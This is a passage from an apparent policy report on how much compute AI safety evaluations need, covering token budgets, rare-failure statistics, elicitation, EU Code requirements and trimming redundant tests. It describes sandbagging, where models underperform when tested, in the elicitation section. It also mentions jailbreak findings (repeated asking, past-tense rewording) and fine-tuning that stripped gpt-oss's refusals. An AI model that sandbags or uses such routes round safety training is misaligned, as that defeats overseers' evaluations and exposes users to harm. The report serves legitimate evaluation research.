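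The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, using the 2.5-million-token limit. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. A government that relied on tests at the lower limit would underestimate both what models can do now and how soon they will be able to do more.

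On the five other tests, McFadyen and colleagues compared their largest budgets with those typical of published evaluations. The gains are averages across models, in percentage points (or the equivalent on HealthBench's scale).

| Test | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
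| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests are small because their usual budgets are already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model's score levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and using over 600 times as many made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit, but a model giving medical advice has no such check.

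A large token budget doesn't have to be expensive. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by UK AISI with the security company Irregular, ran hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens. The average run cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, running 100 tasks five times each would cost about $5,000.

### When more tokens stop helping

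AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for its tests by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve stops growing as the token budget rises. If the range is still growing at the largest budget tested, that budget is too small, because the model may have failed some tasks only because it ran out of tokens. If the range has stopped growing, more tokens would be wasted.

McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of the curve:

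slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀2

The slope is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and AISI treats anything below 1 as close to flat. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million. The slope is 3 ÷ log₁₀(2), or about 10 points, so the budget is too small. In the study, all ten models that tried the short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so AISI hasn't yet reached a minimum informative budget for those tasks.

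Raising the budget until the curve is completely flat could take an enormous amount of compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four systems kept improving, though eventually each tenfold increase in budget helped less than the one before.

The evaluator can stop earlier if a higher success rate wouldn't change the decision. Once a model has shown a dangerous ability, more tokens would show only how much further it can go. If it hasn't, the slope gives a rough estimate of how many more tokens it would need. Suppose the developer would add safeguards at a success rate of 60%. At 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, the model above would need about 50 times its budget, or 2.5 billion tokens per attempt. At $5 per million tokens, that is $12,500. A criminal gang could afford that, so the developer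 should treat the model as dangerous or run the longer test. The projection assumes a constant slope, but *When Agents Slow Down* suggests that the curve would flatten, so the true cost is probably higher. AISI is working on better methods for predicting the results of long runs from short ones.

A flat curve can also mislead. The version of FrontierMath that McFadyen and colleagues used has only 12 tasks, so each model made 60 attempts with feedback and 60 without. In either condition, one extra success between half the limit and the limit would add 1.7 points to the score and give a slope of 5.5. Chance in a single run can therefore make a flat curve look steep or hide a real rise.

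The curve also depends on how the model is allowed to use its tokens. The HealthBench curve looked flat when models made one long attempt. When the researchers split the same total budget across ten attempts and counted the best one, the share of good answers rose from 50% to 78%. But on FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should try both before deciding that more compute won't help.

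Knowing why runs ended also helps in setting a token budget. When models weren't told whether their answers were right, 34% of TerminalBench runs ended because they ran out of tokens. No HealthBench runs ended that way, since the models kept giving equivalent answers until the software stopped them. A larger budget could help those TerminalBench runs but would not have helped the HealthBench runs.

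Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success is high when runs are very short, because they rarely succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to hopeless runs. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good estimate of what a money-conscious attacker would choose. It is a poor limit for testing whether the model can do a task at all, because the model may need a larger budget to solve some tasks.

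An evaluator can choose a first token budget from the time a skilled person would take to do the task. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly in line with that time. AISI suggests thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Its fitted relationship is less steep than these figures, implying at most 40 times as many tokens for a 40-hour task as for a one-hour task. Token needs also vary widely around the fit, so the evaluator should then check the curve.

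Readers of published evaluations often can't make that check. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that reported results on the tests they studied, and 42 gave no token budget.

### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

A model that can do a dangerous task may still do it very rarely without being asked. Evaluators need many runs to measure how often this happens, even if each run is short.

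If a model fails with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so an evaluator who sees no failures in n runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same bound to ordinary software, where showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion runs without a failure.

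Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs with no failures. At that rate, a model that handled a million tasks a day could still fail 100 times a day. The cost depends on the length of each run. The table uses a price of $5 per million tokens.

| Failure rate below | Clean runs needed | Cost at 200,000 tokens a run | Cost at 50 million tokens a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $300 | $75,000 |
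| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $3,000 | $750,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $30,000 | $7.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $300,000 | $75 million |

The hypothetical developer spends $6 million a year on all its safety work. It could easily pay for 30,000 short runs, but 30,000 long ones would cost more than that. Evaluators should therefore find out whether a failure can appear early in a task, in which case short runs are enough. If the failure appears only after hours of work, the developer may have to accept a weaker bound on the failure rate or install safeguards without knowing the rate.

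The price of $5 per million tokens is probably too high for long runs. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for two of Anthropic's models. That is $0.85 per million tokens, probably low because much of the input is cached. At that price, the test estimated at $7.5 million would cost about $1.3 million.

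The bound holds only if the runs are independent and representative of real use. Evaluators often write a few prompts and run many variations of each, and a model that handles one variation well will probably handle the others well too. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective runs = n ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

Here k is the number of runs in each group of similar prompts, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If the 30,000 runs came from 1,200 groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1, they would provide as much information as about 8,800 independent runs. The bound would weaken from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 2,900. Writing more varied prompts would prevent this loss with no extra compute.

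Unrepresentative prompts are a worse problem, because no number of failure-free runs on them can bound the failure rate in real use. Kaur compared two common sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The prompts in each set resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The gap is partly intended, since attackers don't write like ordinary users, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to compare the prompts with. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which a small change, putting a harmful request in the past tense, was enough to get around a model's safety training.

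Developers' reports of zero failures are often hard to interpret for these reasons. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines several such reports. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google made between 5 and 30 attempts per task. None of these counts can be used directly as n in the 3/n formula. A "0%" reported without counts may also have been rounded down from a small nonzero rate.

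Importance sampling is one of several methods that can reduce the number of runs. Evaluators draw answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the original model would produce a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 runs and the altered model once in 100. The evaluators count each occurrence from the altered model as a thousandth of a failure. In 10,000 runs they would see the answer about 100 times and could estimate the original model's rate, whereas the original model would probably not have produced it at all. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this method to estimate how likely a given request is to get a harmful answer.

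The method breaks down if the altered model misbehaves in different ways from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the altered model seldom produces a kind of failure that the original does produce, the few examples that turn up get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. The evaluators may also see no failures of that kind and report a rate that is too low.

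Another approach is to extrapolate from a smaller test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each of many test queries produces a bad answer. It then uses the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest among far more queries, such as the billions a deployed model might receive. This replaces a test too large to run, but it works only if the test queries are like the ones people will send.

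Skilled testers can also replace a great deal of compute. In an example of Kaur's, which uses invented percentages, a team attacks a model until it succeeds or gives up, and would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the team gives up, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to fixed prompts, assuming a dangerous model would fail such a prompt once in 1,000 times and a safer one half as often. The number of prompts is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence a test provides. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the team used, because each prompt depended on earlier answers.

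### Bringing out a model's full ability

A model may fail a test because the prompt was unclear, it lacked a tool, or it refused the task. Evaluators try to bring out the most a model can do with methods such as better prompting, tools and extra training. This is called elicitation, and it can take more compute than the test that follows.

McFadyen and colleagues found that simply letting models submit more than one answer raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 when it wasn't. Whether a test should give this feedback depends on the danger it measures. Hackers find out at once whether an exploit worked, so a hacking test should tell the model too. People who can't check the answer to a difficult question get no such feedback, so a test that provided it would exaggerate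 how much the model could help them.

The guide to automated evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, includes elicitation experiments in the design of the test, before the main run. Suppose an evaluator tries ten combinations of prompts and tools on 20 practice tasks, with three runs of each. That is 600 runs, compared with 500 for a main test of 100 tasks run five times each. The evaluator will discard all but one of the combinations, but needed those runs for the same reason that the Olmo team needed to test the learning rates it rejected. The practice tasks should be different from the main ones, because otherwise the winning combination's score may be due to luck. Some evaluators also train a model to bring out its worst behaviour, which takes more compute.

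More compute won't help much if a model is hiding what it can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models performed worse in evaluations than elsewhere, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. A model that recognised a test and held back could produce both a flat curve and 30,000 clean runs. Those runs would all depend on the same choice, so they might provide little more evidence than one. Running the test on a reference model with the dangerous ability doesn't solve this if the reference model performs at full ability and the model being evaluated doesn't. Evaluators then need other evidence, such as the model's reasoning or its internal activity.

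### Testing for what will soon be cheap

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) argues that expensive tests are valuable even if no attacker could currently afford to use a model that way, because the price won't stay high. Models can do more when their users pay for more reasoning, but the price of any given level of performance has been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Thorough testing might cost millions of dollars a year and would show what many people will soon be able to do cheaply. An attack that takes $12,500 of tokens today would cost about $1,400 in a year at the slow end of that range and $14 at the fast end.

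AISI's comparison of open models, which anyone can download and run, supports this argument. In mid-2026, the best open models matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, an open model released four months later. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later. Downloaded models also lack most of the safeguards that a closed developer can apply.

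However, Cottier says it is unclear whether prices will keep falling so quickly, and the range is too wide for precise planning. Much of the fall also comes from newer models, so attackers may not be able to use the tested model more cheaply next year. An expensive test may be most useful to people other than the developer, such as the banks and hospitals that have a few months to improve their defences, so, as with safeguards, the developer will tend to pay for too little testing. A developer about to publish a model's weights has a stronger reason of its own to test, because it can't withdraw the model if attacks become affordable later.

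### Time and access

Outside testers often can't use the compute they have. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some now get days with a model before release, down from weeks. Many share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits how many tokens they can use. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

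If the developer limits usage to 2 million tokens a minute, the 30,000 short runs would take about two days, which is manageable. The 30,000 long runs would take about 17 months, and spending more money would not speed them up unless the developer raised the limit.

Some tests need resources other than compute. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a test in which models would try to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

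Giving testers more access to a model can reduce the compute a test needs. If they can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, they can sometimes measure a tendency directly instead of estimating it from repeated runs. If they can use a version without safety training, they won't spend runs on refusals. Charnock and colleagues recommend these kinds of access for models much more capable than earlier ones. They acknowledge that the probabilities could help someone work out a model's design, and that a version without safeguards could do harm if it leaked. But they think secure interfaces and legal agreements could control most of this risk.

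Companies mostly give testers access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with them. That gives testers a reason not to complain about a short test or a low limit.

### What the EU Code requires

The European Union has gone furthest in setting out what evaluators should get. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) describes the EU's code, published in July 2025, as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that Meta said it would not sign, and judges the safety chapter much stricter than companies' existing practice.

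An appendix to the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to give their evaluation teams "adequate compute budgets" that allow for sufficiently long, parallel and repeated runs. Signatories must also provide adequate staff, engineering support, information and access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable evaluation period for most risks and methods. Elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve, which gives evaluators a basis for choosing a token budget.

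These terms apply to outside evaluators as well as the developer's own staff. A signatory must appoint outside evaluators unless it has searched and found nobody qualified, or its model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe.

The code doesn't say how much compute to use. A fixed number of chip-hours would soon be out of date, and would be too much for some tests and too little for others. But the word "adequate" lets the developer decide how much is enough, even though the developer also pays for the compute and wants to release the model. An evaluator could make the requirement more precise by stating the failure rate that the test must rule out and showing whether measured capability was still rising when the tokens ran out.

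Even the code's figure for testing time, 20 business days, is only an example. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 about two months after the code came out, with less than a week of outside testing, far short of that example. This doesn't prove a breach, because the period may vary with the risk and the method, and the duty to use outside evaluators has exceptions.

Industry objected to these terms while the code was still a draft. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that giving outside evaluators time, engineering support, compute budgets and "non-restrictive" access would go far beyond existing norms. It proposes that the drafters accept other outside scrutiny after release, such as independent research and rewards for people who report flaws. It also warns that overly detailed rules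 could lock in today's methods and divert safety staff to paperwork.

Under the final text, companies should provide "adequate" access and consider the security risks, which answers part of the objection. The text rightly keeps the requirements for time and compute, because research after release can't inform the decision to release. If a company runs its own model, it can still respond to later findings by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model, but once it has published the weights, those findings come too late.

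## Cutting redundant evaluation without losing safety information

Developers can waste compute on evaluation as easily as on training, by running tests whose results they could have predicted or using thousands of questions where a hundred would have led to the same decision. Cutting this waste frees compute to investigate what developers don't yet know. But most methods for trimming evaluations are designed to preserve leaderboard rankings, while a safety test often has to detect something that barely changes a model's average score.

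### What tests cost

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey by a research group called the EvalEval Coalition, collects the costs of running a full test on one model or agent.

| Test | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | A language model on 42 sets of tasks | $85 to $10,926 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | An agent on 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
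| GAIA | An agent on questions that need web searches | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| The Well | A model design, trained on 16 sets of scientific data | about $2,400 |
| MLE-Bench | An agent in 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | An agent reproducing 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison of nine models on nine agent tests. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each, but each combination of model and agent framework tried each task only once. Eight attempts at each task would cost about $320,000.

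Repeated attempts at the same task show how consistently an agent succeeds. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on one attempt to 25% when it has to succeed on all eight attempts. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, the agent would pass fewer than 2% of tasks eight times in a row, so it must be reliable on some tasks and almost always fail on others. A company that wants the agent to change customers' bookings needs to know this. If only the average score matters, the compute is better used on new tasks, because one attempt at each of eight tasks gives a better estimate of the average than eight attempts at one.

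Higher spending doesn't guarantee a better score. On Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on websites, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. The agents used different models and frameworks, and a two-point gap on 300 tasks could easily be chance, so we can't tell which is better. But using the cheaper agent would cut the cost of repeated runs to about a ninth. Kapoor and colleagues also found that a higher reasoning setting didn't improve results in 21 of 36 comparisons. For Anthropic's models, the high setting was only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so this result is weak evidence against the multimillion-token budgets that some safety tests need.

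Developers also run the same test many times during training. The research group EleutherAI released 154 saved versions of each of its 16 Pythia models. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, point out that testing every saved version can cost more than pre-training.

### Shorter tests with nearly the same ranking

Perlitz and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to run the core of HELM, which has 65,000 questions in 16 groups and can take over 4,000 chip-hours per model. Removing most of the questions hardly changed the models' ranks, but removing whole groups did. Their method, Flash-HELM, therefore keeps every group and tests a new model in stages:

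1. Ask the model 20 questions from each group and rank it against models that have already taken the test.
2. Look up how many places the rank could be off with a sample of this size.
3. Stop if the model would still rank low after allowing for that error.
4. Otherwise, repeat with 50 questions, then 200, then 1,000, and finally all of them.

If Flash-HELM's first stage ranks a model 30th, give or take six places, testing stops there, because hardly anyone needs to know whether the model is really 26th or 33rd. A model that might be the best gets the full test. On seven models not used to design it, Flash-HELM gave nearly the same ranks as the full test, often with 100 to 200 times less compute.

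Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, saved compute by choosing the most informative questions. They cut MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from about 14,000 questions to 100. They used item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing, which gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β − α·θ))

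Here θ stands for the model's abilities, α for how much the question depends on each ability, and β for the question's difficulty. The researchers estimated α and β for every question from the results of about 300 models that had been run on the whole test. They then sorted the questions into 100 groups with similar values and kept the most typical question from each. A question that represents a group of 280 counts for 2% of the score.

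A new model answers only the 100 questions. Its answers give an estimate of θ, and the formula predicts how the model would do on the other 13,900. The final score combines these predictions with the actual answers. This score was off by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 4 for only one of 99 models. With 100 questions picked at random, the average error would be about 4 points for a model that gets half the questions right.

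Careful selection may help less on other tests. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, compared methods on 70 tests. When they kept a tenth of the questions in text tests, the average error was 3.3 points with Polo and colleagues' method and 3.2 with random selection. Random samples occasionally give large errors, because models tend to fail on the same questions and an unusually easy sample raises all their scores. Ling and colleagues reduce this risk by running a few models that take little compute on a larger pool of questions and drawing many random samples from it. They keep the sample on which these models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. This lowered the average error to 2.7 points.

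Agent tests are harder to shorten because they have fewer tasks and each task requires a long run. With a tenth of the tasks, even the best method in the same comparison was off by 4.8 points on average.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes testing new agents only on tasks of medium difficulty. The information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the agent solves it. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 10%, and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. The tester first runs five to ten agents on every task, then keeps the tasks with success rates between 30% and 70% for new agents. On seven tests, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which Hugging Face describes as a 2- to 3.5-fold reduction. The correlation between agents' rankings on the remaining tasks and on the full test stayed at about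 0.9 or higher.

Estimates of the agents' actual scores were much less reliable, especially for agents with unfamiliar frameworks. Ndzomga therefore advises against using the filter to support claims about an agent's absolute capabilities, and many safety decisions depend on such claims.

*EarlyEval* (2026) saves compute by stopping the agent partway through each task and predicting whether it would have succeeded. This is risky for tests of hacking ability, where models solve some tasks only after tens of millions of tokens. A predictor trained on weaker models could wrongly predict failure for a run that would have succeeded later.

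Whole tests can also be redundant. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 tests. A model's scores on five of these tests predicted its other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. *BenchScope* (2026) found that a leaderboard of six tests provides about as much information as two independent tests.

In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's collection, the median correlation between a test and its best match was 0.97, though some pairs had only five models in common. The lowest of these correlations, 0.62, was between a set of safety tests and a programming test. One set of safety tests is weak evidence, but the result makes sense because general ability explains most test scores, while safety also depends on how the developer trained the model to behave.

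### Tests that train models

None of these methods works well when each measurement is a training run. Scoring a model design on The Well takes 80 runs, because the tester trains it on each of 16 datasets at five learning rates. Each run takes 12 hours on one H100, for a total of 960 H100-hours. Leaving out a dataset would remove a scientific problem from the test, and shorter runs would measure how quickly a design learns, which may not match how good it eventually becomes. The tester could stop runs with the worst learning rates early, but the results would no longer be strictly comparable with published ones.

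The same problem arises when an agent does the training. RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering, has seven problems, each with up to eight hours on one to six H100s. One pass takes 56 to 336 H100-hours, even if the agent writes few tokens. One version of PaperBench costs less than half as much as the full benchmark because it doesn't run the agent's code, but it therefore can't show whether the code reproduces the original results.

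Safety evaluators face this limit when they fine-tune a model to bring out its abilities or to test whether a user could remove its safeguards. If they stop the fine-tuning halfway to save compute, a dangerous model may look safe.

### What a shortened test misses

Suppose a model gives dangerous help on 1 in 1,000 prompts. A test with 100 random prompts has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of finding no cases, while a test with 14,000 prompts would find about 14. The two tests would probably give similar average scores, because these failures lower the average by only 0.1 points. A shortened test can therefore estimate the average score to within 2 points and still miss the problem completely.

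Choosing the 100 prompts by item response theory wouldn't solve this, because the method relies on past results, which can't reveal a kind of failure that no past model had. If every earlier model handled a prompt safely, the method can't distinguish it from thousands of other prompts that every model handled safely, and one prompt will represent them all.

Mid-difficulty filtering has a similar weakness because it removes the tasks that few or no agents have solved. Those tasks contribute little to a ranking, but the first agent to solve one may also be the first that can carry out a serious attack.

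Repeated attempts also matter more for safety than for ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods of getting around the safety training of three open models. The models sometimes refused at first, then gave an unsafe answer when asked again. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attack methods.

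*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes ordinary sampling as infeasible for failure rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, so evaluators need a method such as importance sampling. This method requires an altered model, which *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* creates by adjusting the original model's internal activity so that it produces unsafe answers more often. A team could also search for prompts that cause failures, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), such a search gives no estimate of how likely those failures are in ordinary use.

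How far a team can shorten a test therefore depends on the question it has to answer.

| Question | Can the test be shorter? | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of a model is more able? | Yes, often by 100 times or more for question sets | Some questions from every subject |
| What is its average score? | Yes, if an error of a few points wouldn't change the decision | A full test before release |
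| Which agent is better? | Yes, by about half to two-thirds | Occasional full tests to check the ranking |
| Can it do a dangerous task at all? | Only by stopping once the answer is clearly yes | The hardest tasks and large token budgets |
| How often does a rare failure occur? | Not by using fewer ordinary prompts | Enough runs, or a method such as importance sampling |
| What could someone train it to do? | Hardly | Complete training runs |

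Short tests have an important safety use because they make it practical to test a model often during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues in a post quoted by Axios that a misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests. A developer could run a short test every few days to detect any sudden rise in ability, and run the full test after finding one.

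### When several groups run the same test

Hugging Face describes a developer paying for a set of agent tests, an academic group paying to repeat part of it, and then an auditor and a journalist each paying again. They usually publish only average scores, so none of them can build on the others' runs. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) counts 29,923 attempts by 54 models in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data, but many other combinations of model, framework and test were never run because of the cost.

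The EvalEval Coalition has created a common format for sharing detailed results. It argues that using each result from an expensive test twice would save more money than all the compression methods combined. Reuse would save only half the cost, compared with 99% for a well-compressed question set, but the claim is plausible because reuse also works for PaperBench and The Well, which are expensive and hard to compress.

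Detailed records also allow checks that would otherwise require new runs. Kapoor and colleagues found from their logs that one τ-bench agent had test examples in its instructions. They had already paid for its runs and had to discard them. If an earlier user had published logs, someone could have found the error just by reading them.

Other researchers can also regrade stored answers. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, attacks in less widely used languages succeeded 96% of the time according to a keyword check, but only 2.7% according to a model that followed detailed scoring instructions. Another group could investigate that disagreement without rerunning the tested models.

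However, some problems don't show up in the records. Kapoor and colleagues found that providers sometimes change a model without changing its name, so an old result may no longer apply. A developer could also publish only its good runs. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) notes that developers report most scores for leading models themselves, and that independent checks come weeks to months after release. A developer benefits from a reassuring safety result, so someone with no stake in the result should repeat at least part of the test.

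A second tester can check a developer's results by repeating only some of the tests. If the developer misreported 50 of 1,000 results, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Agents don't always give the same result twice, so the tester would need to run a task several times before treating a mismatch as an error. The tester, rather than the developer, also has to choose the sample, after the developer has submitted its results.

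Testers can't safely share everything. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that developers can train models on public prompts and tune them to public graders, which raises scores without making models safer. Records of successful attacks could also help attackers. Testers could limit access to this material to government institutes and other trusted evaluators. They would also have to agree on definitions and grading, because existing jailbreak tests differ in both, which makes their results hard to compare.

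### Trimming the invented developer's tests

Suppose the invented developer uses 1 million of its 3 million safety hours for a regular set of tests and the rest for research. It could trim the tests in six steps:

1. Write down the decision that depends on each test, and drop any test whose result couldn't change it.
2. Stop repeating identical tests on the same model, but rerun a random tenth of them as a check.
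3. Shorten tests that only compare models, keeping some questions from every subject.
4. Try each shortened test on a model with a known problem, and restore the full test if the short one misses it.
5. Run the full tests on every model that might be released, including the hardest tasks.
6. Give the saved hours to tests that haven't yet settled their question.

The table shows a possible result, in thousands of H100-hours.

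| Tests | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about dangerous knowledge | 200 | 22 | Full test for 5 of 50 versions, a hundredth of it for the others |
| Comparisons of agents | 250 | 150 | A fifth stay complete, and the others use half the tasks |
| Dangerous tasks | 250 | 205 | A second team had used 50 on identical runs, and a tenth of these remain |
| Rare failures | 150 | 150 | None |
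| Tests that train models | 150 | 150 | None |
| Total | 1,000 | 677 | |

The developer saves 323,000 hours, worth about $650,000. More than half of this comes from the questions about dangerous knowledge, which take 4,000 hours per version when run in full. A developer that already used short tests during training would save much less.

If the developer used all the saved hours to test for rare failures, it could do about three times as many runs. If none of them failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. This is worth doing if the developer would release the model at the lower rate but not at the higher one. If it would make the same decision either way, it should use the hours to give models more tokens on the dangerous tasks, provided their success rates are still rising when the tokens run out.

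## Dividing compute that serves both safety and capability

The invented developer's regular tests take 677,000 H100-hours after trimming, and its account lists them all under safety. Suppose an engineer notices that the hacking tasks would make good practice problems and trains the next product on them. The compute already used for those tasks hasn't changed, but it now serves both safety and capability, and nobody can say exactly how much belongs to each.

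Dual-purpose compute produces results that serve both safety and capability. It is hard to divide between the two, just as a farmer who raises sheep for wool and meat can't assign any part of the feed to the wool alone. Before choosing a rule for dividing the compute, an accountant has to find out what the two purposes share, which may be a whole training run, a set of tasks, or only an idea.

### Training from human preferences

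In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then trains the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The people comparing answers favour clear, correct help as well as refusals to help with a crime, so one training run makes the model both more useful and safer.

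Nearly all the compute here serves both safety and capability. All the comparisons train one reward model, and every update changes the same parameters. One could count the comparisons that involved harmful requests, but they would achieve little without the others, because a model that had learned only to refuse would be harmless but useless. The comparisons involving harmful requests also have commercial value, since few companies would buy a chatbot that might tell their customers how to make a weapon.

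Researchers disagree about how much RLHF improved capability. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by someone who had worked on the method, one reader attributes most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Others credit the free, convenient chat interface, or think that imitating good dialogues would have worked about as well. The closest thing to an experiment is a comparison of two OpenAI models. The older one, text-davinci-002, was trained to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly, while text-davinci-003 was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model. One commenter thought the difference was real but modest. However, OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

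A developer could measure how much RLHF adds to its product's usefulness by training one version of its model with RLHF and another by imitation alone, on the same material. The measure would be the extra compute that the second version needed to become as useful as the first.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't stop people from training it further, so it needs to know how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this for gpt-oss before OpenAI released it. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a seven-figure budget for GPU time, which would buy between 500,000 and 5 million H100-hours at $2 an hour.

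The researchers first removed gpt-oss's refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible at biology with a web browser and at hacking with a terminal. On OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than the company's closed model o3 on one test and lower on the others. Its improvement in hacking was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and it stayed below o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk, and these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

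The researchers needed tools at least as good as an attacker's, so they relied heavily on product work for the test. They used the same reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models, and they included browsing data from the training of Deep Research, a commercial product.

Safety research could also improve capabilities. The researchers used o3 to insert errors into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them, and a developer could use the same exercises to improve a product for scientists. They also learned that the hacking agent failed because it managed its time badly, abandoned promising approaches and made mistakes with its tools. Engineers would want to fix these faults in any agent. OpenAI didn't release the fine-tuned weights, but a developer that withholds weights can still reuse the tasks and the lessons.

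Only some stages of such a project serve both safety and capability. A model that complies with any dangerous request is of little use as a product, so the compute used to train it to stop refusing counts as safety compute. The browsing practice could help both. An accountant should therefore measure the compute for each stage separately and apply a rule for dividing shared compute only to the stages that could serve both purposes.

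### Tests that turn into training

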